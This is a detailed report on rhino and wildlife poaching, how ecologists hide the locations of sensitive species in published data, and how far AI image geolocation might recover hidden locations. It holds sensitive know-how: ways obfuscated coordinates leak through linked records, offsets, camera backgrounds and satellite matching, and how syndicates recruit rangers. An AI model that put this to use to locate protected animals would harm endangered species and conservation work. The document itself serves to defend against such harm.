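Poachers killed 175 rhinos in Kruger in 2025, up from 88 the year before, according to the official count (SAnews, *Poaching declines by 16%*, 2026). Dion George, then the environment minister, wrote in *Minister Dion George on rhino poaching* (2025) that investigators had linked the start of the surge, in December 2024, to employees who failed polygraph tests. The Citizen's *Good news for South Africa's rhino poaching fight* reports that the park dismissed seven ranger staff. A failed polygraph is weak evidence on its own, however, and Carnie's *Rhino killers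 shift their sights back to Kruger National Park* (2026) reports that conservation officials blamed the dehorning of rhinos at another large park, which they said had driven poachers to Kruger. Both explanations could be right, since gangs new to Kruger would have had a greater need for inside help.

Syndicates also use social media, but the evidence from Kruger is about finding people to recruit. In *Poachers' partners*, a manager at the park told Ngwenya that syndicates follow rangers' accounts and movements before approaching them. Rangers in debt to loan sharks are particularly vulnerable. Rangers who refuse may face threats to their families.

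### Three kinds of poacher

The table compares what organised gangs, distant collectors and local hunters know at the start with what location data could add.

| Kind of poacher | What they already know | How they learn the rest | What location data could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised rhino or tiger gang | Which park to enter, and often the terrain | Scouting, or paying staff for animal and patrol locations | A good deal if the animals are scarce, but nothing about patrols |
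| Distant collector of reptiles or plants | What the species is worth and roughly where it lives | Hiring a guide or finding an experienced partner | The exact site, which may stay correct for years |
| Local hunter for meat | Paths, seasons and the habits of the animals | Going out often, or asking neighbours | Almost nothing, if the animal is common |

The evidence is uneven. TRAFFIC's interviews included nobody convicted of hunting for meat or collecting reptiles. Abalone divers are the closest match to local hunters because they live near the abalone they take, although they sell it for export. Cycad dealers are the closest match to distant collectors, although most of their customers are in South Africa. For tigers, the crime script from the Russian Far East doesn't show how much research data would help poachers.

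One plausible hypothesis is that data adds most for the distant collector, who lacks local knowledge and whose target stays put, and least for the local hunter. Besides knowledge, the number of attempts a poacher can make is important. If the chance of finding the target on one trip is *p*, and each trip is independent of the others, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* trips is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

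Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the comparison. A local hunter who has a 20 percent chance of success on each outing and goes out 50 times a year is almost certain to succeed at least once. Data might save him a few evenings, but it can hardly improve his chance over the year. A rhino gang that has a 10 percent chance each night and risks only five trips has a 41 percent chance overall. If data raised the nightly chance to 25 percent, the overall chance would rise to 76 percent, an uplift of 35 percentage points. A collector who flies in once with a 2 percent chance of finding a plant might have an 80 percent chance with its coordinates, an uplift of 78 points.

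These numbers fit the hypothesis, but they would not if the collector could hire a guide who already gave him a 60 percent chance. The coordinates would then add only 20 points, less than they add for the gang. Collectors do hire guides. The dealers who wanted the Laotian newt paid local people to gather it, and the cycad offender found an experienced partner. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for a collector who works without local help, such as the travelling couple in the South African succulent case, or for a species that hardly anyone living nearby has noticed.

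The hypothesis also needs a condition for local hunters. Data adds little when a hunter wants a common animal that he can look for whenever he likes, though a map of abalone reefs could still show a diver what his competitors were hiding from him. A local hunter who turns to a rare animal in a guarded park has few chances to find it, which puts him in a position much more like that of a rhino gang.

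### Do insiders make data security secondary?

A park that encrypts every collar can still lose its rhinos, because some of the people who need the information to protect the animals are willing to sell it. Rademeyer describes employees who also told gangs where patrols would be, hid rifles for them and took the horns out of the park. One laundry worker received thousands of rand for smuggling in a rifle among the linen. On this view, a park with limited money should spend it on ranger pay, protection from threats and financial investigations before it spends more on protecting data.

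For Kruger, that order of priorities seems right. Investigators there found payments to dozens of employees, and none of the Kruger cases described here depended on a stolen tracking file. But the argument applies only where there is an insider to bribe. If a gecko lives in an unguarded cave, there are no rangers to bribe, and if only a few biologists know about the cave, their records may be the main thing to protect.

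Insiders can also leak digital records, so bribery and data security are partly the same problem. The best example is from Ujung Kulon National Park in Indonesia, the only home of Javan rhinos. Police investigations indicated that two gangs killed as many as 26 of them between 2019 and 2023. Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *African and Asian Rhinoceroses*, put the remaining population at a minimum of 50.

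One gang's leader was a local man from a family of hunters. According to court records reported by Mongabay (2024), he had a summary of individual rhinos photographed by camera traps from 2010 to 2023, maps of where rhinos had been from 2020 to 2023, a map of the guards' entry and exit points, and a flash drive containing these and other records. Prosecutors argued that the information was instrumental in the killings.

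Accounts of where he got it conflict. Mongabay's *Javan rhino poacher gets 12 years in record sentence for wildlife crime* (2024) reports that the court found he had stolen four camera traps and used their data to map the rhinos. Anonymous sources told Mongabay's Indonesian team that a man who helped with patrols had leaked the files. The head of the park denied that any insider had leaked data, and said that some of the information was online and that the documents were minutes of conservation seminars. He later said an expert witness had submitted them at the trial, but the judges said they were among the evidence seized from the poacher's house.

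The whole collection is unlikely to have come from four stolen cameras, which would hold only the pictures taken since someone last emptied their memory cards, not a 13-year summary of individual animals. At least the summary probably came from the park's own records, either because someone leaked it or because the park shared it too freely.

It is harder to say how much the files helped. The gang leader's documented horn sales ran from 2020 to December 2022, but some records in the files date from 2023, so he must have obtained or updated part of them after those sales. The man suspected of the leak reportedly also trained him and told him about gaps in the rangers' schedules, so he might have found rhinos without the files. On the other hand, Javan rhinos are so hard to find that in the 1980s a well-known wildlife photographer needed years to photograph one.

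The case does show how much a single leak can contain. A flash drive can hold years of records from across a park, while a ranger who makes a phone call can pass on only what he has seen or heard. With a live feed, a single shared password could reveal the location of every collared animal until someone cancels it. The Kruger manager who spoke to Ngwenya had a similar worry about surveillance rooms and asked what would happen if syndicates infiltrated their staff.

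Remote access could also remove the need to recruit anyone. Recruitment is risky for a gang because the person it approaches may report it, and because payments leave a trail. In the case of the two veteran rangers, investigators found dozens of transactions over five years. The *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026) from the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, lists unusual deposits into rangers' accounts as a warning sign. Guessing a password would involve no payments to an insider, although the server might record the login.

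This method is possible but has not been documented in rhino or tiger poaching, and the login attempt at Panna failed. A gang with a stolen feed of animal locations would still need a way to avoid patrols, which a corrupt ranger can also provide. But if the same system displayed the rangers' positions, the gang could get both the animals' and the rangers' locations from one login.

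## How do ecologists hide the locations of sensitive species?

Passwords and careful hiring protect data that stays inside a park, but ecologists also publish much of what they record so that other scientists, planners and landowners can use it. Because anyone can read published data, ecologists alter what they publish about sensitive species, which are those that people could take, harm or disturb if their locations were published. Making a published location less exact is generally called obfuscation, though on websites it is also called blurring, fuzzing, obscuring or "denaturing".

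### Rounding the coordinates

Generalisation means rounding a record's coordinates or reporting only the larger area it falls in, such as a grid cell, a county or a river catchment. *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data* (Chapman, 2020) recommends using a grid. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international network that pools occurrence records from many suppliers, published the guide. Several organisations have based their own rules on it or on its 2008 predecessor.

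The publisher only has to round off decimal places. A latitude of 12.3456 degrees becomes 12.35 when rounded to 0.01 degree and 12.3 when rounded to 0.1 degree. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres long everywhere. A degree of longitude is that long only at the equator and shrinks towards the poles, where the lines of longitude meet. A cell measuring *s* degrees on each side therefore covers roughly:

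area ≈ (111 × *s*)² × cos(latitude) square kilometres

To compare these areas with what one person could search, suppose a collector looking for a small plant walks at 2 kilometres an hour and checks a strip 10 metres wide. He covers 0.02 square kilometres an hour. The speed and width are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes an eight-hour day.

| Cell size | Area at the equator | Area at 60° latitude | Time to search the whole equatorial cell |
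|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 degree | 0.012 km² | 0.006 km² | About 37 minutes |
| 0.01 degree | 1.2 km² | 0.6 km² | About 8 days |
| 0.1 degree | 123 km² | 62 km² | About 770 days |
| 0.2 degree | 490 km² | 250 km² | More than 3,000 days |

If the cell holds a single plant, the collector would find it, on average, about halfway through the search. Rounding to 0.001 degree would barely slow him down, and Chapman reserves it for species under low to medium threat. Rounding to 0.1 degree would make the cell too large for one person to search completely, but few collectors would need to search all of it. If the plant grows only on a kind of rock that covers 2 percent of the cell, and can be spotted from 25 metres on either side of the collector's path, the search would take about three days instead of 770.

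The same rule also protects a species less in Norway than in Kenya because the cells narrow towards the poles. An old iNaturalist help page lists the area of its 0.2-degree cell as about 400 square kilometres at San Francisco's latitude and about 500 at the equator.

Researchers who use generalised data need to know how the publisher generalised it. If the publisher rounded to 0.1 degree, the true location at the equator is at most about 8 kilometres from the published point. If the publisher cut off the extra digits instead, the published point is a corner of the 0.1-degree grid cell, and the true location could be nearly 16 kilometres away. Chapman asks publishers to state the uncertainty and the method, and to alter only the copy they release.

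Ecologists can report a county or catchment instead of a grid cell, but Chapman points out that boundaries change and that the data becomes less useful for many analyses. Software also tends to mark the area with a single point, which can put a coastal species hundreds of kilometres inland.

Place names and dates can reveal a location even when its coordinates are rounded, so some platforms make them vaguer too. iNaturalist replaces a street address with the name of the state and, in some cases, an exact date with the month, according to its page *What is geoprivacy?* In 2018, the NBN Atlas, which pools wildlife records in the United Kingdom, stopped making dates vaguer, according to its operator, the NBN Trust (2019).

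### Moving the point

A random offset moves the published point a random distance within a set radius. Anyone who knows the radius can therefore narrow the true location to a circle of that radius around the published point. A radius of 1 kilometre leaves 3.1 square kilometres to search, and 5 kilometres leaves 79. iNaturalist began with the larger radius. Ken-ichi (2011) announced in *conservation status, obscured coordinates, ranges*, a post to its users, that public maps would show threatened species at a random point within 5 kilometres of the true one.

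Chapman strongly recommends against random offsets, which produce false locations that look exact. Generalising a location to a grid cell makes it less precise but keeps it true. Most data holders who answered a survey for the guide preferred generalisation, and some were "aghast" at the idea of faking coordinates. They also said that random offsets took more work and made mistakes more likely.

iNaturalist now combines the two methods. It places a random point inside the 0.2-degree cell that contains the true location, gives the point a different marker on the map and states its accuracy as the diagonal of the cell, about 31 kilometres at the equator. This answers most of Chapman's objection, because a careful user can see that the location is vague. A careless user who plots the points and ignores the accuracy figure could still place a woodland orchid in the middle of a lake.

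A location can also be less well hidden than the radius suggests. *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?* (2021) reports a case study with a 1-kilometre offset, in which satellite data and a few simple rules cut the area likely to contain a camera by 87 percent.

### Withholding and delay

For the species at greatest risk, Chapman advises releasing no coordinates, or only a region as large as a county. The Australian state of New South Wales releases no records of the Wollemi pine, a rare tree, because it considers publishing even a general locality a threat. *The FrogID dataset* (Rowley and Callaghan, 2020) describes the first annual dataset from FrogID, an app that Australians use to record calling frogs. The dataset leaves out every record of seven species, but the paper names the seven, so researchers can tell that the records exist and ask for them.

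Withholding a location makes errors harder to catch. iNaturalist has a "private" setting that hides the location completely, but the site advises people to use it sparingly. Without knowing roughly where someone took a photograph, other users may be unable to identify the species or notice that the coordinates are wrong.

Delaying the release of location data suits animals that move. Movebank, an online database of animal tracking data, lets a study's owner withhold recent positions while older ones stay public. Movebank's *Permissions and data sharing* lists delays from 30 days to three years. The owner can also keep the whole study closed until a chosen date up to ten years ahead.

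Many delays in releasing data are meant to protect scientists rather than animals. Lennox and colleagues compared the policies of nine databases as of July 2019. Australia's ocean observing system, IMOS, granted three-year embargoes on acoustic tag data, mainly so that students could publish first, but released satellite-tag positions in real time by default. A researcher who wanted stronger protection for a species had to justify it formally, for example by showing that an endangered animal was attracting controversial public interest. The Ocean Tracking Network kept data closed for two years after the expected end of a tag's life, and the general repository Dryad normally allowed a one-year embargo.

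Three years is long enough to hide a single position of a wandering shark, but not a den that a wolf pack uses every spring. Lennox and colleagues suggest reviewing the protection every five years and renewing it if the danger remains. For a den, reviewers should check whether the animals still use the site.

### Hiding the name or publishing a map

A publisher can also keep the place exact and hide the species. Birdwatchers use eBird to submit lists of the birds they saw on an outing. eBird (2017) explained that the public version of a list would leave out any sensitive bird and show a recalculated total. Readers can still see where and when the outing took place and which other birds were there. Chapman suggests giving only the genus or family, or stating how many sensitive species a survey found.

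Withholding species' names or exact locations can work well for research on many species at once. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution* (Jenkins, Beckerman and colleagues, 2023) argues that journals should require open data but allow exceptions for species at risk from poaching, collection or harassment. It points out that other scientists can sometimes repeat an analysis without the names or exact locations if they have the environmental measurements for each site. Hiding the name does little for a study of one species, since the title usually identifies it. Giving only the family is no better if just one species in that family lives in the area.

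Lennox and colleagues apply the same idea to tags. They advise researchers to restrict the information that links a tag to a species, so that someone who picks up the signal can't tell what kind of animal is carrying it. They also recommend encrypting the signals of sensitive animals and ask manufacturers to offer secure options. Hiding the identities of individual animals is less useful than removing patients' names from a medical dataset, because poachers rarely care which individual they have found.

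Hiding a sensitive species' coordinates may not be enough if other records from the same place keep their exact coordinates. A FrogID recording can contain several species, and the public data includes a recording number, a user number and the time, which can be used to match records from the same recording. If a rare frog and a common frog called in the same recording, the common frog's exact coordinates would reveal the rare one's location. Rowley and Callaghan therefore gave every species in a recording the same protection as the most sensitive species in it. Under their rules, they rounded the coordinates of 1,504 records to 0.1 degree. These records covered 74 species, including some very common frogs.

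Chapman's guide instead recommends leaving related records alone, because scientists use a collector's name and numbering to check data, and removing those details from the sensitive record should be enough unless the searcher has inside knowledge. That is reasonable for museum specimens whose links are hard to follow, but not for FrogID, where anyone could match the recording numbers in seconds.

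Ecologists can publish a map of where a species lives instead of the exact points where it was recorded. In 2017 eBird's range maps showed sensitive birds in squares 20 kilometres across and did not show points when a user zoomed in. Wildlife Insights' *Sensitive Species* allows the platform and its core partners to make other products from the camera locations it hides, provided they never expose those locations. One such product could be a map from a species distribution model, which uses past records and environmental data to predict where a species is likely to occur.

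A habitat map hides a species' location better when the habitat is common. A trapper looking for a bird of widespread forest would still have thousands of square kilometres to search, but a good habitat map for a gecko that lives only in a few caves would show where those caves are. The South African National Biodiversity Institute therefore lists habitat information among the data it may need to restrict, according to Chapman.

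### Exact data for approved users

Tiered access gives the public coarse data and approved users exact data. New South Wales uses three levels for species at serious risk. The public sees records rounded to 0.1 degree. Licensed clients see them rounded to 0.01 degree, which narrows each location to about a hundredth of the area. Some government agencies and researchers can get an exception.

The organisation that supplied the data usually decides who can access it. The NBN Atlas blurs sensitive records automatically when they arrive, and NBN Trust's *Sensitive data* directs anyone who wants the originals to the supplier. eBird handles requests itself and asks applicants to describe their project and how they will use the observations. GBIF decided not to vet users. Logins and user roles are relatively easy to build, but Chapman admits that the guide has no answer to the hardest question,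 which is how to tell a genuine user from a false one.

Vetting also can't control what an approved user does later, as the shark hunt in Western Australia showed. A licence could have forbidden the hunt, but only if the shark researchers had anticipated it and had been free to impose terms on the agency that issued their permits.

On iNaturalist, access to exact locations often depends on the observer, who can choose to share them with another user or a project. The Florida Natural Areas Inventory (FNAI), which keeps records of the state's rare species, needs those locations for its conservation work. In *Obscured coordinates*, FNAI asks observers to change a setting so that its staff can see the exact locations, because some records have a stated accuracy of more than 29 kilometres. A conservation agency that has to ask observers for access is likely to end up with an incomplete dataset.

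Atlas of Living Australia's *Protecting Australia's restricted access plants and animals through better data access* describes a national framework that all of Australia's government environmental agencies helped to write, along with museums, herbaria and research bodies. Before the framework, organisations withheld or altered data under inconsistent policies. Researchers and other trusted users can now apply to all participating data holders through a central service instead of sending each a separate request.

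The framework is not legally binding, according to the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), one of the partners, so an agency can still depart from it. The project has also built a trial version of a secure workspace where, ARDC's *Restricted Access Species Data Pathways From Decision Making to Research* says, registered users can run models on restricted data. If users could export only their results, fewer copies of the exact locations could leak.

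### Who decides that a species is sensitive?

Chapman sets out questions for deciding whether to hide a species' location. Is anyone harming the species, or likely to, and would publishing its location make that more likely? Is the species vulnerable enough for the harm to matter? Would this record help someone harm the species, either alone or combined with other public information? Would withholding the record cause more harm than releasing it? Only after answering these questions does the data holder choose how far to round the coordinates, write down the reason and set a date to review the decision.

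These questions also apply where poaching isn't a threat. Chapman's example is a plant at risk from *Phytophthora*, a disease that vehicles can carry to a new site. Publishing the plant's location could do harm even if every visitor only wanted to look at it.

Many threatened species would not qualify, because hiding a species' location does not help if it is disappearing because of pollution or farming. Chapman therefore expects a list of sensitive species to be much shorter than a list of threatened ones. eBird applied a similar test in 2017, requiring clear evidence that targeted hunting, trapping or disturbance endangered a bird. It excluded birds threatened by habitat loss, introduced species or subsistence hunting. Excluding subsistence hunting makes sense if people who hunt for food near home already know where the birds are.

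eBird's list had 325 species at its launch, according to Audubon. A bird may be on it everywhere, only in certain regions or only in the breeding season. The Java sparrow, for example, was sensitive in its native Indonesia but not in Puerto Rico, where people had introduced it. eBird hoped that the policy would bring in more data as well as protect birds, because it knew that observers had left thousands of individual birds off their lists for fear of exposing them. (It has revised its policy page since, most recently in May 2026, as eBird's *Science and Conservation* shows, so some of the 2017 details may have changed.)

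iNaturalist and Wildlife Insights both started with broad rules and narrowed them. In 2011 iNaturalist hid the locations of every species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rated between near threatened and critically endangered on its Red List. Now users can flag a species, and volunteer curators and conservation organisations discuss whether publishing its location would increase the threat. If they can't agree, staff and partner organisations decide.

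An older Wildlife Insights page, *What is a sensitive species?*, defines sensitive species as all land vertebrates in the three threatened categories of the Red List. The newer rule includes only those whose main threats are hunting and poaching, but adds the species on a version of eBird's list and any species that a project owner asks to protect.

Some governments have kept much broader rules. Western Australia treats every species with a conservation status as sensitive, including those that are merely poorly known (Research Data Australia, 2025). Each country in the United Kingdom has its own list, so a species can be sensitive in Wales but not in Scotland. The bird charity RSPB also restricts whole sites and datasets, according to its *Sensitive Species Records UK Procedure*.

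In its *Data policy*, Movebank leaves the judgement to data owners and expects those with data on at-risk species to choose settings that protect those species. Lennox and colleagues offer such owners a flow chart based on whether the species is vulnerable to exploitation, whether its range is small, whether the data has economic value and whether outsiders can get the tracking equipment. They still think researchers should share their data by default and assess the risk before seeking an embargo.

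| Rules | Who decides what is sensitive | What the public can get | Who can use exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBIF guide (Chapman) | The data supplier | No coordinates, or coordinates rounded to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 degree | People the supplier approves |
| iNaturalist | Curators and conservation groups, with staff settling disputes | A random point in a 0.2-degree cell, or no location | The observer, trusted users and projects, and some conservation bodies |
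| eBird | eBird, with advice from partners | Coarse maps and county-level lists | The observer, regional reviewers and vetted applicants |
| Wildlife Insights | Wildlife Insights, plus requests from project owners | Blurred coordinates for every camera deployment at the site | Wildlife Insights and its core partners, for derived products |
| Movebank | The data owner | Whatever the owner allows | People the owner adds to the study |
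| Australian framework (Atlas of Living Australia) | Agencies and other data holders | Varies by data holder | Approved applicants, through a central service |

### Copies that have already left

None of these rules can retrieve data that someone has already downloaded. Movebank lets an owner make a public study private again, but the open licence still covers any copy downloaded while the study was public. If the owner required users to accept the licence terms, Movebank can provide a list of those who did. The owner could ask them to delete the data, but Movebank doesn't take legal action against people who break a licence.

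Other databases have the same difficulty when they add a species to a sensitive list. eBird releases a new version of its main dataset every month. If it starts hiding a bird's locations today, next month's version will omit them, but anyone who downloaded last month's will still have them. The Australian Government Department of the Environment acknowledges in its policy that access is difficult to restrict once data is public.

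Museum specimens spread locations more slowly but just as widely. Botanists often collect several pieces of the same plant, typically four to six but sometimes more than 80, and send them to other institutions. Each piece may carry a label with the plant's location. Chapman explains that an institution abroad may publish the label because its staff don't know that the species is sensitive in its home country, or because the species became sensitive only decades later. iDigBio, a database that pools specimen records, also publishes what it receives and relies on suppliers to hide any sensitive locations.

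A location is therefore only as well hidden as its most exact public copy. A museum that rounds its record to 0.1 degree achieves little if another institution has put the full label online. Even small differences between lists of sensitive species can expose a location. When Wildlife Insights adopted eBird's list, it removed the birds that eBird treats as sensitive only in certain regions. In those regions, one of these birds could have its location hidden on eBird but shown exactly on Wildlife Insights, unless it met another of Wildlife Insights' criteria or a project owner asked for protection.

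Under several policies, data can't be sensitive if it is already public. The Victorian Government's *Sensitive data decision tree* tells staff to release such data unaltered. This makes sense when the existing copy is easy to find, because hiding the new one would only inconvenience honest users. It makes less sense when the existing copy is a line in a 1970s journal and the new one would be a point on a searchable map. The decision tree misses this difference because it asks whether data is in the public domain, rather than whether it is "readily available", as Chapman puts it.

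Copies can also mislead scientists. Gallagher, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Incorporating citizen science into IUCN Red List assessments* that one sighting can reach a large database through several organisations and appear as several false points. Many organisations remove the observer's name for privacy, which makes these duplicates harder to spot.

### How consistently do organisations apply the rules?

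Researchers have much more evidence about what the policies require than about whether anyone follows them. Chapman reports that organisations have generalised their data inconsistently and documented very little of what they did, so users often don't know that a location has been altered. South Africa's biodiversity institute rounds all its sensitive records to quarter-degree squares, which are about 25 kilometres across and about six times the area of Chapman's 0.1-degree cells. Lennox and colleagues compared written policies but could not tell how often databases refused embargo requests.

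In the iNaturalist forum thread *Should iNat obscure birds hidden/not hidden in eBird?*, a contributor complained that eBird's choices of which birds to hide did not match the birds' conservation status in their region, while iNaturalist's did. One person's experience in one region can't show how common such mismatches are.

A proper audit would take a sample of species whose locations are hidden on at least one platform, look for the same sightings on other platforms and in museum databases, and count how many appear with exact coordinates. No such audit seems to have been published. The auditors would have to report only totals, because a list of the exposed sightings would show collectors where to find the species.

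Part of the inconsistency comes from Darwin Core, the standard format in which most biodiversity databases exchange records. When Chapman wrote the guide, the format had general fields for noting that a supplier had withheld or generalised something, but none specifically for marking a record as sensitive, giving the reason or setting a review date. When an exact record arrives without such a label, the receiving database's managers have to work out for themselves that the species needs protection. A task group is now preparing an addition to the standard, according to TDWG's *Sensitive species extension*.

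## Can AI recover a location that has been hidden?

Obfuscation changes a record's coordinates but usually leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A photograph still shows the ground behind the animal. If several records of the same den each have a different random point, a searcher may be able to combine them to narrow down the den's location. A model trained on other records may also predict where the species lives without using the hidden record. AI can help with each of these methods, but so far it has been much better at identifying the country than at locating a den.

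### One camera in Kenya

In a small founding test, *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?*, Sara Beery and Elizabeth Bondi tried to locate one camera from a network of 100 on a research reserve of about 200 square kilometres in Kenya. They chose a camera whose pictures showed recognisable surroundings and matched the visible features to public satellite data. This narrowed the search area to 2.07 square kilometres when they knew only which reserve the camera was in, and to 0.26 square kilometres when they also had public coordinates within 1 kilometre of the camera.

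The collector imagined earlier, who checks 0.02 square kilometres an hour, could search that area on foot in about 13 hours, compared with 157 hours for the whole 1-kilometre circle. For this camera, publishing a point with a 10-kilometre offset left 5.14 square kilometres to search, more than publishing the reserve's name did, because such a wide circle takes in land outside the reserve.

The 87 percent reduction mentioned in the previous section comes from the paper's abstract and matches the fall from 2.07 to 0.26 square kilometres. It measures how much the blurred coordinates help someone who already has the pictures and the reserve's name. A measure of how much the pictures help someone who already has the blurred coordinates should start from the full 1-kilometre-radius circle, which covers 3.14 square kilometres. The reduction is then about 92 percent.

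Both percentages describe a single camera that the researchers expected to be easy to locate. They did not try the other 99, some of which had no visible horizon, and one success can't show how often the same approach would rule out the right place. Beery and Bondi thought a picture of dense undergrowth would reveal much less about its location. They also pointed out that people who know an area may recognise a particular rock or tree and wouldn't need satellite data.

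PlaNet, the automatic method of the time for guessing where photographs were taken, failed. When Beery and Bondi gave it pictures from the reserve, it proposed large areas of Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa. They suspected that it had learned from tourists' safari pictures. Even a very coarse public location would have been more useful to a poacher than these guesses.

### What general-purpose models can tell from a photograph

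Image geolocation means inferring where a picture was taken from what it shows. PlaNet did only this, but general-purpose multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can now do it too. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested two inexpensive ones on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after excluding famous landmarks and removing location data from the files. Gemini-3-Flash placed 26 percent of the photographs within 1 kilometre of the true location, at about 17 US cents a picture. GPT-5-mini placed 17 percent within that distance.

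AI models can locate a scene much more accurately than people can. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could move through a scene before answering, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometres and named the right city half the time. The human benchmark was a median error of 996 kilometres, with the right city named 7 percent of the time.

These scores depend heavily on the pictures and on how the researchers question the model. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash placed only 21 percent of the pictures in one standard set within 25 kilometres of their true location, compared with 58 percent in Shi and colleagues' test. Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini's success within 1 kilometre rose from 8 to 17 percent when they replaced a single direct question with a structured search. Larger models were available by late 2026,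 so these figures probably underestimate how well a determined searcher could locate similar pictures.

The table shows how much ground each level of accuracy leaves to search.

| Distance from the true spot | Area of a circle with that radius | Share of Gemini-3-Flash's guesses within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.1 km² | 26% |
| 25 km | About 1,960 km² | 58% |
| 200 km | About 126,000 km² | 79% |
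| 2,500 km | About 19 million km² | 95% |

A poacher learns nothing new from a guess accurate to within 25 kilometres, because it leaves at least four times as much ground to search as the cell that iNaturalist already shows for a hidden record. A guess accurate to within 1 kilometre would narrow the search a great deal. Coarse guesses matter more when a publisher has withheld the location completely, although the species' name often reveals the country or region.

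### Pictures without buildings

The most accurate guesses relied mostly on things that wild places lack. Shi and colleagues found mentions of signs in Gemini-3-Flash's written reasoning for 69 percent of the photographs it placed within 1 kilometre, small pieces of infrastructure in 66 percent and architecture in 56 percent. For photographs it placed only roughly, plants and climate each appeared in 75 percent. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer, but the pattern makes sense because a shop sign may hang in only one street, while a type of vegetation may cover half a country.

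Natural scenes made up 145 of the 525 photographs, so the overall percentages mix them with streets and houses. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested wilderness separately, though with only 20 scenes. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 69 out of 100 on the main set of city street views and 48 on the wilderness scenes. GPT-4o scored 68 and 43.

A model that scores 48 may be of little use for finding an animal. The score averages three components: whether the model names the right country, city and street; how often its guesses fall within each of five distances of the true location, from 1 to 2,500 kilometres; and its median error. A model that always named the right country but never the right city or street, and whose guesses were always 100 kilometres off, would score about 49.

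In *Around the World in 80 Timesteps*, Dufour, Picard and colleagues (2024) built a specialised geolocation model and tested it on wildlife photographs from members of the public, covering 10,000 species. Its error was about 2,500 kilometres, compared with about 10,000 for random guesses. On street-view images, the same method named the right country 76 percent of the time and the right city 5 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better on wildlife, but their error would have to be several hundred times smaller to beat the coarse location already shown on iNaturalist's map.

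Many wildlife photographs are close-ups with little background to analyse, so the animal itself may be the best clue to the location. Dufour and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, which narrows the location to Australia but no further. Identifying a gecko species that lives in a single range of hills would narrow it much more, even if the background were completely blurred.

Specialised models can be far more precise where they have plenty of reference pictures. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) describes a model for Western Europe that could locate both rural and urban pictures to within 200 metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with a hint about the region, was competitive with it only when the margin of error was 100 kilometres. Beery and Bondi had suggested that models trained on camera-trap pictures might be much more accurate than PlaNet. A large public archive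 with exact coordinates could supply that training material. If a project published exact locations for its common species, someone might then be able to locate nearby cameras whose coordinates it had hidden.

### Matching the ground to the view from above

A poacher who already has a park's name or a blurred location only needs to match a ground-level photo to aerial images of a fairly small area. Robotics researchers study this matching problem because vehicles can lose satellite positioning under trees.

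Most methods for finding where a picture was taken work poorly in forests. In *M3GA-Wild*, Griffiths, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) tried to match pictures taken from the floor of two Australian forests to aerial photographs, counting a match as correct if it was within 30 metres. On average, even the best standard method's top match was correct less than 2 percent of the time, although many of these methods exceed 90 percent in cities. Training a picture model alongside laser scans raised the figure to 4 percent. It reached 33 percent when the researchers limited the search to places within 50 metres of the true position.

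Laser scans were much easier to locate than photographs, because the shape of a stand of trees changes less between ground and aerial views than its appearance does. The best method for matching ground scans to aerial scans ranked a correct location first 88 percent of the time. Ordinary camera traps don't make such scans, but researchers who scan a forest plot from the ground could reveal its location by publishing the data, even without coordinates.

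Recovering a location is only somewhat easier in more open country. *GOOSELoc* (Deuser, Mortimer and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from four cameras on a vehicle driving on roads, farm tracks and forest tracks in southern Germany. Each model had to work out where the vehicle was within an aerial photograph about 205 metres across. Without a compass heading, the best camera-only method had a median error of 25.5 metres, compared with 41.5 metres for always guessing the centre of the photograph. One competing method with a rough heading was off by 14 metres on paved roads and 27 metres on unpaved ones.

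These results don't necessarily contradict the Kenyan test, because the tasks were different. Griffiths and colleagues needed a correct place to rank at or near the top of a list, whereas Beery and Bondi only had to rule out most of the area. Beery and Bondi's camera also had distinctive features in view, and a person chose which ones to look for. A closed canopy hides from above most of what a camera on the forest floor can see. A camera in open savanna with distinctive features in view is therefore at much greater risk of being located than one facing a thicket.

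Beery and Bondi also had to understand satellite data and write software. A current general-purpose model can help with both, so repeating their test takes less skill than it did in 2021, even if automatic matching is still poor. Measuring the danger properly would require a random sample of cameras rather than one chosen because it looked easy to locate. The testers would give a searcher only the public version of each record, then report how large an area remained after the search was narrowed and how often the camera was in that area.

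### Protecting the picture

Deleting the GPS tag from a picture file is necessary but not enough to hide where it was taken. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that all the visual evidence remains in the picture. Many trail cameras also print a strip of text across each frame, and project staff should check that this text doesn't include the name of the site.

Beery and Bondi suggest the simplest defence, which is to position cameras so that the horizon and landmarks are out of view. This has no drawback if the animals use several paths, but ecologists can't always choose the view. A camera at the only waterhole in a valley has to face the waterhole, even if there are landmarks behind it.

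Removing the most revealing pictures from a collection can protect a person who posts holiday photographs, but it does little to hide a camera trap's location, because every frame from the same camera has the same background. A project could instead crop each published frame to the box that MegaDetector draws around the animal. Other scientists could still check the species, but the crop would remove the habitat and perhaps the rest of the herd.

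Editing a picture to mislead a model works well on ordinary photographs. Shi and colleagues developed a method that changes a few details, such as the wording on a sign, so that they point to a plausible false location. It cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of locating pictures to within 1 kilometre from 26 to 4 percent. Erasing the revealing details was much less effective. In a test with GPT-5-mini, erasing them reduced the success rate from 17 to 11 percent, while false clues reduced it to 2 percent.

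This suits a tourist's photograph better than a scientific archive. Signs and writing are easy to change, but a wild scene may have none, and its hills and vegetation are much harder to alter convincingly. The edited picture would also be false evidence, a problem close to Chapman's objection to random offsets. Editing might still be acceptable for a publicity photograph of a rare orchid next to a signposted trail, although cropping out the sign would be more honest.

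If the editor moves pictures of the same place to different false locations, a searcher can compare them and discard the details that disagree. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest using the same false location for every picture taken at a given place.

### Why repeated offsets average out

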